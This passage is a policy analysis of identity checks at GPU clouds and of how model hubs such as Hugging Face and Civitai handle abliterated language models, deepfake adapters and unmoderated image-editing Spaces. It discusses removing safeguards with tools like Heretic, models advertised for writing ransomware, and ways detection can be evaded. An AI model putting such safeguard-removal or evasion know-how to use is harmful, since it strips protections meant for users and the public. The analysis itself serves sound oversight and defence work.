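*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares two rounds of an experiment that Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a decade apart. In 2010–11 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. The emails came from fictitious consultants who wanted to set up a company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would have to provide. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and some of the wording, so that some customers looked much riskier than others.

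They counted a firm as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it required no ID. In 2020–21 they repeated the experiment with about 5,400 emails and a new list of firms.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted a certified copy of an ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
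| Wanted an ordinary copy of an ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22 percent of the firms' replies offered a company without requiring any identification. By 2020–21 the figure was about a quarter. The lists of firms differed, so the apparent increase may not be real, but a decade of new rules produced no visible improvement.

The researchers also worked out how many firms a customer would have to contact, on average, to find one that asked for no ID:

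firms to contact = 1 ÷ share that want no ID

The answer was about 11 in the first round and 10 in the second. This matters for computing because a customer needs only one provider that does not check. Even if 96 percent of GPU clouds turned away or identified everyone, someone trying them at random would need about 25 attempts, which would take an afternoon at a few minutes each.

Firms in rich countries were worse at checking customers' identity than firms in the offshore centres those countries often criticise. In the first round, a customer had to contact more than 25 firms offshore to find one that didn't check identity properly, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In 274 of their 660 replies, American firms asked for no ID. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found firms in OECD countries less compliant.

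Findley and colleagues found that places with stricter laws on paper had more compliant firms in 2010. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for 17 percent of the variation between places (r² = 0.17), which seems modest.

Firms hardly distinguished between low-risk and high-risk customers, which is the most worrying result for computing. The researchers later approached banks and other financial companies and found much the same. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that these institutions also kept accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. In 2019 David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the international standards, complained that the checks too often became "a tick-box process".

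Findley and colleagues also describe how Britain's public register of companies, which collected names without verifying them, once listed an owner called Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The American cloud rule would likewise have left anyone who claimed to be American unverified.

Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of cloud companies or domain registrars. The shell-company results may be too pessimistic for the largest clouds, since some incorporation firms attract customers by offering secrecy, while Amazon or Microsoft would lose little by asking for a name. The Department of Commerce says four large providers dominate the American market. The many small firms that rent out GPUs are harder to predict, but auditing them would be cheap. Researchers could apply for accounts, posing as customers who present different levels of risk, and record what each firm asked for.

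### Who pays for the checks

Identity checks burden all customers, almost all of whom are harmless. When OpenAI announced verification, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objected to handing over biometric data that a partner company might lose to hackers or sell in a bankruptcy. A provider that stored copies of passports for two years, as the American draft might have led some to do, would become a more attractive target for theft.

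Some honest customers also fail the checks. In the thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user could not complete OpenAI's verification because the software that read their document was set up for another language. A reply said the system did not allow a second attempt and support staff could not reset it. The harm was limited because the user kept access to OpenAI's existing models. The same failure would be more serious for a student who can't afford any GPU beyond the one in a free notebook, and students are also less likely to have a payment card or an institution that will vouch for them.

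The cost to companies is uncertain. The Department of Commerce estimated that its rule would cost the industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year, depending largely on whether it affected 25 firms or 1,837. It also estimated that identifying one customer would take 20 minutes. Assuming an employee costs $60 an hour, each check would cost $20, which is 50 times the computing cost of a 40-cent job. A provider would pay this only once per customer, and software could do much of the work, but a free notebook service has no revenue from that customer to cover it.

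Strict checks may also send people elsewhere. Some commenters on the American rule expected foreign customers to leave for providers in other countries if the government restricted their accounts, and others thought skilled attackers would get past identity checks anyway. Egan and Heim share the first concern and want other governments to adopt matching rules. Critics of a White House plan to have banks check citizenship, quoted in American Banker's *Experts celebrate White House reversal on bank citizenship EO*, similarly argued that families pushed out of regulated banking would move their money where nobody monitors it.

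Industry objections deserve some scepticism. The Record reports that NetChoice, a trade group representing Amazon and Google, used its comment on the cloud rule to attack Microsoft, warning that the rule would make the government more dependent on Microsoft. Identity checks would certainly lead some people to go elsewhere, especially to sellers who offer models with the safeguards already removed and ask for no ID, but nobody has measured how many would give up instead.

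The usual reply to these objections is to match the checks to the risk. A phone number might be enough for a free notebook, while a customer who wants dozens of GPUs would show documents. The American draft allowed for this. Providers could design their own procedures, and the Department of Commerce could exempt a provider that had a good programme for preventing abuse. But in the audits, firms did worst at judging risk, so a provider that relied on its staff's impression of each customer might inconvenience the wrong people.

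A fine-tuning provider can inspect the job, so it could let most customers train with an ordinary account and ask for identification only when an audit flags the data or the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, it would ask at most 128 customers, most of them innocent, for documents. Harmful jobs that the audit missed would still run without a verified name attached. A GPU cloud couldn't use this approach because it has no audit.

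## How model hubs handle models with safeguards removed

A model hub stores and distributes the models its users upload and can examine them for as long as they stay online, whereas a GPU cloud provider never sees the models its customers make. A hub can therefore find models with their safeguards removed fairly easily, but deciding whether to take them down is harder.

Hugging Face is the most important hub here, with more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Civitai is best known for image generators, so its rules deal mainly with what the images show. Ollama, which helps people run language models on their own computers, offers a model called Llama 2 Uncensored in its library. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large Chinese hub.

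### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded no changes to the policy between May, when it began tracking it, and its latest capture on October 21, 2026.

The policy bans "Restricted Content", which is "subject to immediate action", according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent among the banned categories. The policy also bans violations of privacy and intellectual property.

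Hugging Face's rules on hacking come under a heading about platform abuse and spam. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, they forbid "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The same heading includes bans on cryptocurrency mining, trading rewards for likes, and bulk advertising. This suggests that the drafters were thinking mostly of people who attack the hub and its users, for instance by uploading a file containing a virus. But the wording is broad enough to cover a model that helps someone attack a hospital.

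None of these clauses mentions models with their safeguards removed. But in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face says it "may also moderate other types of Content" as machine learning creates new challenges. ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria and doesn't require the company to give notice. Hugging Face could therefore take down every abliterated model under its existing rules, and uploaders can't tell from the policy whether it will.

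Removal is only one of the available actions. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, Hugging Face may also

- ask the uploader to change the content
- "unrank" it, which should mean that fewer people come across it
- label it Not for All Audiences
- restrict interactions
- suspend or close the account.

The list doesn't include gating. It is explicitly incomplete, so Hugging Face could presumably require gating, but at present uploaders can choose whether to gate their own models.

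Under the policy, the company takes these actions after it receives and reviews a report. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, a user who reports a repository (the page that holds a model's files and description) chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and explains it. The report then opens a public discussion, where the uploader can answer and other people can add evidence. Because the discussion is public, it may also deter people who would rather not openly accuse the maker of a hacking tool.

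An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

### Why these rules do not settle the matter

A moderator can judge most posts by reading them, but a model is harder to judge because it is both content and a tool. Its weights store what it learned in a form nobody can read, and its answers depend on what each user asks. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which announced an earlier revision of the rules, similarly says that the risks of models need more analysis than those of static content.

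The ban on malicious code is hard to apply to abliterated models because it can be read in two ways, and neither depends on whether a model was abliterated. If it covers any model that can write malicious code when asked, it would include the original GLM-5.3 and probably most good coding models on the hub. If it covers only models made for that purpose, it would leave out a model that somebody abliterated because they were tired of refusals.

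The other hacking rule depends on what somebody designed a model to do. Two people could upload identical weights, one describing them as a tool for attacks and the other as a tool for research. Only the first would clearly break the rule, though a criminal could use either upload. Even the word "offensive" in a description doesn't prove much, because security firms use it for authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

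Hugging Face also considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Moderators can judge the model's origin and its developers' handling of it from the model's page, but they will usually know little about how it has been used, since people can run downloaded models in private.

Hugging Face's policy has a stricter test for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, reflecting a duty imposed by Australia. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate such material, whatever their purpose in uploading it. The two models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot that had their safeguards removed complied with almost every request, so their makers would have trouble showing that they had met this test. Hugging Face has no similar test for hacking.

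Hugging Face also knows from experience why people want models that refuse less. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into its systems. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this did not work. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack material, which safeguards can easily misclassify as preparation for a new attack. Boudier advises other security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. This advice supports open weights more than abliteration, but a team whose open model also refused would have an obvious reason to download one with its safeguards removed.

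### Counting the stripped models

Public counts of models with safeguards removed use different methods. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported on May 31, 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure for July based on three tags, including "heretic", which refers to a program that automates abliteration. A 2025 academic study searched by keyword.

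| Date of count | Number | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face (NPR) |
| 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching keywords (academic study) |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face (NPR) |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (Stokel-Walker) |

Only the two NPR figures are nearly comparable, and they show a tenfold increase in about two years. The rise from 6,000 to 6,500 between May and July may not be growth, because the July count includes more labels. The 2025 figure is the highest of the four, probably because a keyword search finds untagged models.

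New tools explain some of the increase. NPR cites research by Alice, an AI security company, which found that Heretic had become more popular since February. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, says abliteration used to require a senior data scientist, but now a laptop costing about $400 is enough. His claim fits the small models that most people can run at home, but it can't be true of a model as large as GLM-5.3.

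The 6,500 tagged models make up about 0.2 percent of the 3 million on the hub. Both numbers count uploads, and people often upload the same model several times in different formats, so there are fewer than 6,500 distinct models with the tag. The tagged count also leaves out stripped models whose uploaders did not label them. Neither number measures use, and a few widely downloaded models could matter more than many that nobody downloads.

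### The October removal

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It was a likely candidate for removal because its description came close to the wording of the ban and because CAISI, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Similar models stayed up. On November 11 Stokel-Walker reported that the hub still held

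- another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who said it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests and required users to accept conditions before downloading it
- an "unrestricted" version of another large model, Kimi K3.1, also from that uploader
- an abliterated version of DeepSeek-4.1 advertised for cybersecurity
- a model with "OffSec", short for offensive security, in its name
- a GLM-5.3 version from a different uploader, "built for offensive cybersecurity".

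The makers of the last one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing).

Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. A rule about purpose would explain why the first uploader's other models survived, since "abliterated" and "unrestricted" describe how a model behaves, not what it is for. That rule doesn't easily explain why the last model on the list survived. If Hugging Face acts mainly on reports, perhaps nobody had reported that one. A new policy can't explain the removal, because ConductAtlas recorded no change to the policy's text between May and late October.

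Even a clear ban doesn't guarantee removal. Hugging Face's policy plainly forbids sexual images of celebrities, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the hub for making them.

If a model's description decides whether it stays up, the October removal mostly gives uploaders a reason to write blander descriptions. That would still do some good, because inexperienced attackers would have a harder time finding a model that isn't advertised for attacks, and the uploader would get less publicity. But the weights would be just as useful to anyone who found them.

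### The dispute over hosting

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". He worries that open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, so anyone can now have advanced capabilities without safeguards. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously.

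Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, sees a gap between that and hubs offering the finished models to everyone without restriction. The size of that gap depends on the model. If a hub takes down a stripped version of a small model, the next person may need only an evening to make another. For GLM-5.3, Anthropic estimates that even an experienced team would need about $1,200 of computing. Taking down stripped versions therefore hinders people more when the models are larger and more dangerous, at least until somebody uploads another copy.

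Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). In the same report, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't outweigh the risks and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, rejects the idea that a model with its safeguards removed is a weapon. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." Weidmann calls safety training censorship and compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals also use. Weidmann also told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

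This argument has some force against a ban on all models with safeguards removed, because vetted organisations can already get closed models with fewer restrictions, while a student or volunteer usually can't. The argument is weaker as a defence of hosting a model that its makers advertise with a demonstration of ransomware.

何 reports that Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has the figures to confirm or refute this. NPR found only anecdotes, which describe varied uses. Some people on X said they used abliterated models to generate pornography. Somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. Schwartz, whose company tests models for safety, told NPR that such models also help catch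 bad actors and support security research.

Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a US government-supported research centre in Omaha, worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about their tone. Some respond enthusiastically to plans to build a bomb, which Hunter thinks could push an isolated person further towards violence. The comparison with a search engine omits this risk, which doesn't arise when someone simply finds the same information elsewhere.

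Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 paper provided the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi now wants something between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost no restrictions, with researchers looking for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A security tester could then have a model that writes exploits but still refuses to help with a nerve agent. Such a model would meet much of the legitimate demand, and a hub could reasonably treat it differently from one that refuses nothing. It wouldn't satisfy Weidmann, who objects to developers making these choices at all.

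### Four ways to find a stripped model

According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading a model. These scans check for hidden programs that could harm the user's computer. A model with its safeguards removed can pass them because its files are safe to open.

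The easiest way for a hub to find models with safeguards removed is to search names, tags and descriptions for words such as "abliterated". This works because most uploaders want people to find their models, but they would have a reason to stop using the label if the hub started removing everything that carried it. The search can also flag models that still have some safeguards. Somebody might call a model "uncensored" because it writes explicit fiction, although it still refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

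A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from its contents. Identical files always produce the same code, and with a good method two different files almost never do. After removing a model, a hub can save the fingerprints of its files and automatically block uploads of exact copies. Fingerprints can also help identify a model's parent, because any file the uploader left unchanged will match the original.

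Changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint completely. People routinely compress models to fit them on home computers, so many copies of a model the hub has taken down won't match its fingerprint, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Fingerprints also can't identify a model with its safeguards removed if moderators have never seen it.

**Comparison with the original weights.** A hub usually holds both the stripped model and the original, which puts it in a good position to compare them. For each matrix of weights W in the original and the corresponding matrix W′ in the upload, it can calculate the relative change:

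d = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ‖W‖

The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An exact copy gives d = 0. A larger value shows that somebody changed the model, but not why, so the hub would also have to look at which weights changed and in what pattern. Because abliteration targets only refusal, it should leave a narrower pattern than most full retraining.

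TRACE shows that weight changes can reveal harmful fine-tuning. But Bao and colleagues tested it on fairly small fine-tuned models, so its results don't show how well it would detect abliteration or work on a model like GLM-5.3.

Comparing a model's weights with the original's is also unreliable when the uploader doesn't name the original or has blended several models together. Compression can hide a small edit because it rounds almost every weight. A developer who retrains a model to stop it refusing harmless medical questions may change some of the same weights as someone who removes its refusals altogether.

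The most direct way to detect removed safeguards is to run the model, ask it harmful questions and count the refusals. A short test can be enough when safeguard removal has a large effect. In Anthropic's tests, abliteration cut GLM-5.3's refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90 percent to 12 percent or less. If a hub asked 20 such questions and flagged any model that refused ten or fewer, it would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of misclassifying either a model that refuses 90 percent of the time or one that refuses 12 percent of the time, assuming the answers are independent.

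Real uploads will be harder to judge, because many ordinary models refuse much less often than GLM-5.3 did in that test. The average refusal rate in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot was 57 percent, though the pilot included two models with their safeguards removed. A fixed pass mark would therefore flag some models that nobody has altered, and it would be fairer to compare each model with its own original.

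Raw models, which have not been through post-training, also cause false alarms because they fail the test even though nobody has removed any safeguards. Comparing their weights with the developer's release would immediately show that they are unmodified.

A refusal test can also miss a model that has lost its safeguards in only one area. If somebody removes only the refusals about hacking, a test of 20 questions spread over ten subjects would include about two on hacking, and the model would probably pass. The hub could ask more questions about each subject, but this would cost more. Models that comply only under particular conditions, like some that the auditing agent examined, could also pass.

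These methods work better together. A hub could use labels and fingerprints to find the obvious cases, compare the remaining language models with their originals, and run refusal tests on those with suspicious weight changes.

### What it would cost to test every model

Suppose a hub with 3 million models ran a refusal test on all of them, and each test took ten minutes on one processor:

3,000,000 × 10 minutes = 30,000,000 minutes = 500,000 hours

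At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this comes to $1 million. Testing only the 6,500 models tagged in July would take about 1,083 hours and cost less than $2,200.

Ten minutes of testing is more than a small language model needs and far too little for a very large one. If 10,000 of the models each needed 16 processors for an hour, testing them would add 160,000 processor-hours, or $320,000. Other uploads, such as image classifiers, wouldn't need a refusal test because they don't answer questions. The hub would have to test each new upload, but it would need to retest existing models only if it changed the questions.

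Reviewing the results could cost about half as much as the computing. Suppose 10,000 of the 3 million models are stripped of safeguards, and the test catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 9,500 stripped models and 29,900 others, so about one alert in four would be correct. If a person paid $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each alert, reviewing all 39,400 would cost about $591,000. Comparing weights first should reduce that cost considerably, since it would clear the raw models.

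These rough figures put the cost of a full search at a few million dollars at most, so cost is a weak excuse for Hugging Face not to look. Reviewers would still need a rule for deciding which models to remove. Under the present policy, a reviewer who confirmed that a model refused 3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92 percent for the original model, would not know whether to remove it.

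Hugging Face could publish the result without settling that question. It already shows users the results of its malware scans, and it could show refusal rates in the same place. This would alert businesses that had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, as well as anyone choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot. But it would also give people looking for models without safeguards a reliable way to rank them. Hugging Face could limit this by showing a warning instead of the exact score.

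A stricter option is to combine the refusal test with a test of ability. Hugging Face could leave thousands of small stripped models alone and require gating or removal only for those that can build exploits about as well as GLM-5.3. This fits the risk better than a rule based on descriptions, since a weak model that refuses nothing is not much help to an attacker. Testing hacking ability takes far longer than asking 20 questions, but the hub would need to do it only for the largest models. Someone would also have to choose the threshold, and the restrictions would fall on the models that legitimate security testers most want.

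### Nvidia's agreed purchase

Nvidia may soon have a say in these choices. On September 3, 2026, the chip company announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The companies expect to close the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), though some coverage describes it as complete. The purchase still needs regulators' approval, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator.

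Nvidia could probably afford the $1 million test, which would cost less than 0.01% of the hub's purchase price. Huang, who runs Nvidia, says the company can help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation. He also promises to keep the hub open to models from every developer.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to be cautious about restrictions. It sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Huang calls it the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. Nvidia added a warning to its filing that governments could restrict open-source models and harm the platform. That risk might lead it to resist limits on stripped models, if it sees them as a first step towards limits on open weights, or to remove the worst stripped models before a government decides to do more. Hugging Face will make these decisions until the deal closes.

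## What happens after a model is banned or removed

We can learn little about what takedowns achieve from a single removal, like the one Hugging Face made in October. The evidence is much better for deepfake models, which generate pictures of a particular real person. People often use them to make sexual images of women without their consent. Civitai, which hosted most of these models, banned them all in May 2025, and two researchers already had a record of what it deleted.

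Most deepfake models are adapters, small files that let an image generator reproduce one person's face. These adapters add an ability, unlike abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed. But deleting either kind of file from a hub doesn't stop anyone who already downloaded it from uploading it elsewhere.

### The Civitai ban

Civitai sold memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spent to generate images, so it depended on card payments. Payment companies objected to some of the content it hosted. Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

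Civitai lost its card processor anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site announced on a Monday that card payments would stop that Friday, May 23. After that, users could not buy Buzz or start a membership.

The same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment companies and to new laws in the United States and Europe, which Civitai cited. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The payment companies could act faster, since they needed only days to cut off much of Civitai's income.

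Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, had already measured how common these models were. They collected Civitai's records of more than 40 million images and 231,252 models, up to January 2025. Civitai had marked 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters, about 15 percent, as imitating a real person. Wagner and Cetinic used language models to interpret the file names and identified 8,243 people. Actors were the most common group among both women and men.

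*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) counted almost 35,000 deepfake models across Civitai and Hugging Face, nearly all of them aimed at women. Some imitated Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each.

After the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That is well above Wagner and Cetinic's January count, perhaps because users uploaded more in the following months or because Civitai had not marked every such model.

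### How the copies came to light

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and some users saved copies in that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people had joined the group that organised the effort.

Wagner and Cetinic had kept records of the deleted models. They gave the reporter a spreadsheet listing each model's name, former address and fingerprint, which the reporter used to trace copies on Hugging Face. An outsider normally could not have counted these copies without such records, because a deleted page leaves nothing to compare an upload with, and the new pages did not show whom the models imitated.

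The share that reappeared there is roughly

5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10 percent

The true figure could be lower, because Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and people may have uploaded some of them more than once. It could also be higher, because 5,000 was also a minimum and the group was still adding models when 404 Media counted them.

The 10 percent figure also covers only one site. Many Civitai users had moved their models to Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, according to 404 Media (2025). Nobody counted those copies, or the ones people kept on their own computers or passed around privately, so the figure does not show that the other roughly 90 percent of the models had disappeared.

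Tensor.Art soon stopped being a refuge. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how, in July 2025, the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of pressure from payment companies. That pressure changed the rules at two hubs within about two months. It would be harder to apply to Hugging Face, where people usually download models for free.

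### What Hugging Face did with the links

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the re-uploaded models were still on Hugging Face. Transformer then sent the company links to the models it had examined. By July 24 Hugging Face had removed some of them but not all. A model for making videos of an actress stayed up, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15.

A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that staff were always working to identify content that broke the company's guidelines, and invited people to report it. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for these models itself.

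Hugging Face could have looked for copies of the deleted models fairly easily. It holds every uploaded file, so it could have checked the files' fingerprints against the list of deleted models. This would have found exact copies, and people saving an archive have good reason to keep the files unaltered. Just a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and Transformer found that Hugging Face had left those accounts open, with many other models of the same kind still on them.

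Hugging Face did more over the following year. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some or all of the content from the uploaders it had identified was gone, though most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts. It also found tools for making sexual images of senior American politicians. So Hugging Face removed models that reporters had pointed out, but similar ones stayed up or appeared later.

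### Tools that need no download

By 2026 people could make a sexual deepfake without a model trained on images of the person shown. General image editors can alter any photograph, and Hugging Face hosts many of them as Spaces, demonstrations that run in a web browser. In July, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) published *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of these tools for the European non-profit AI Forensics.

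The sample started with up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. A language model, GLM-5.2, then searched the code of those that produced images or videos for any check on what users submitted or received. Only 3 percent of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

This would matter less if the models refused such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces by giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, plain request to undress the person. Seven complied. The sample is small, but these models were among the first a visitor to the site would see.

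To find out what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The language model Gemma 4 sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

They classed about 789 of the requests, or 73 percent, as sexual. Of those, 83 percent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph, and 95 percent of the people targeted were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 percent, targeted a minor.

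Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it might also be too high. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, which would count as a new submission. The Spaces may also attract an unusual share of people whom ChatGPT and Gemini refuse, since people who only want to remove a background can use those services. The figure is good evidence about these editing tools but not about Hugging Face's users in general. It is also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people.

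Only 3.6 percent of the requests involved recognisable individuals, but the Civitai models mostly imitated people with enough of a public record for a language model to name them. Deleting all of those models would have done very little for most of the people in the photographs that users submitted to these Spaces.

Hugging Face has far more control over a Space than over a downloaded model because it runs the Space on its own machines. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that AI Forensics wants the company to filter requests, photographs and results across the whole site, so that protection no longer depends on each Space's author. Bouchaud told WIRED that most of the tested Spaces could produce nonconsensual sexual images and that people were using them for this.

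AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the study, but did not quote a reply. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### Buying access to a stripped model

Customers can also pay a company to run a language model with its safeguards removed. Abliteration, a Palo Alto company named after the technique, offers such models through a web page and an API. On August 31, 2026, it released one based on GLM-5.3. In October it added a cheaper one based on a version of DeepSeek V4.1 (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*).

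Customers of this kind of service don't need to use a model hub, run a data centre or understand how abliteration works. If Hugging Face removed every copy of GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its safeguards, Abliteration could still sell access to its own copy.

The company describes its customers as "product owners and defenders" who need models that are good at hacking. It also mentions red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder called Devon said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves.

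But the company has few ways of knowing whether its customers are defenders. SC Media reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Abliteration also promises on its page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, not to keep what customers send or receive. That protects a security firm's confidential work, but it also means the company would have no record of a suspect's conversations to give an investigator.

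Abliteration says its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). It also lets business customers add their own restrictions, and says it is working on preventing violence. But Wright cites tests by TechCrunch in which the service agreed to write a program for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

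Critics object to the business as well as the models. 商傳媒 quotes the investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen, who fears a grey market where companies buy jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous abilities without oversight.

Still, a company with an office and paying customers is easier to influence than a group of anonymous archivists. Like a fine-tuning API provider, it could verify its customers, keep records of the riskiest requests and close accounts. It also depends on banks, card companies and suppliers of computing power, any of which could require such checks as a condition of doing business, though they can do nothing about a file that people already have at home.

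### What earlier takedowns achieved

Nobody has measured whether taking down stripped models reduces their use. Other campaigns against online abuse have lasted long enough for people to measure the results, and three resemble parts of this problem.

**Known abuse images.** Since 2009 many websites have used PhotoDNA, a tool developed by Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid, to recognise previously identified images of child sexual abuse. It uses fingerprints that still match after small changes, such as resizing. Facebook found that more than 90 percent of the material it reported to the American authorities in October and November 2020 was identical or looked very similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the material.

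Those figures can support either side. People kept uploading the same material for years after the authorities knew about it, so removal did not eliminate it. But a website that matches files can catch most copies automatically for as long as it keeps checking. Without matching, removals don't last. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which sends removal notices to websites, reported in 2021 that almost half the images and videos in its notices were ones it had already flagged to the same company.

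Fingerprint matching would have worked well on the copies from Civitai, because a list of fingerprints existed and the copies were probably exact. It would work less well on language models, because many copies are compressed, which changes their fingerprints. There is also no shared list of models with their safeguards removed. Companies can share a list of child abuse images because nearly every country bans them and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to post one, but many security testers have a legitimate reason to want an abliterated model.

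Paid denial-of-service sites, known as booters, charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Most of their customers lack the skill to do this themselves, so booters are a useful test of what happens when an easy way to attack disappears.

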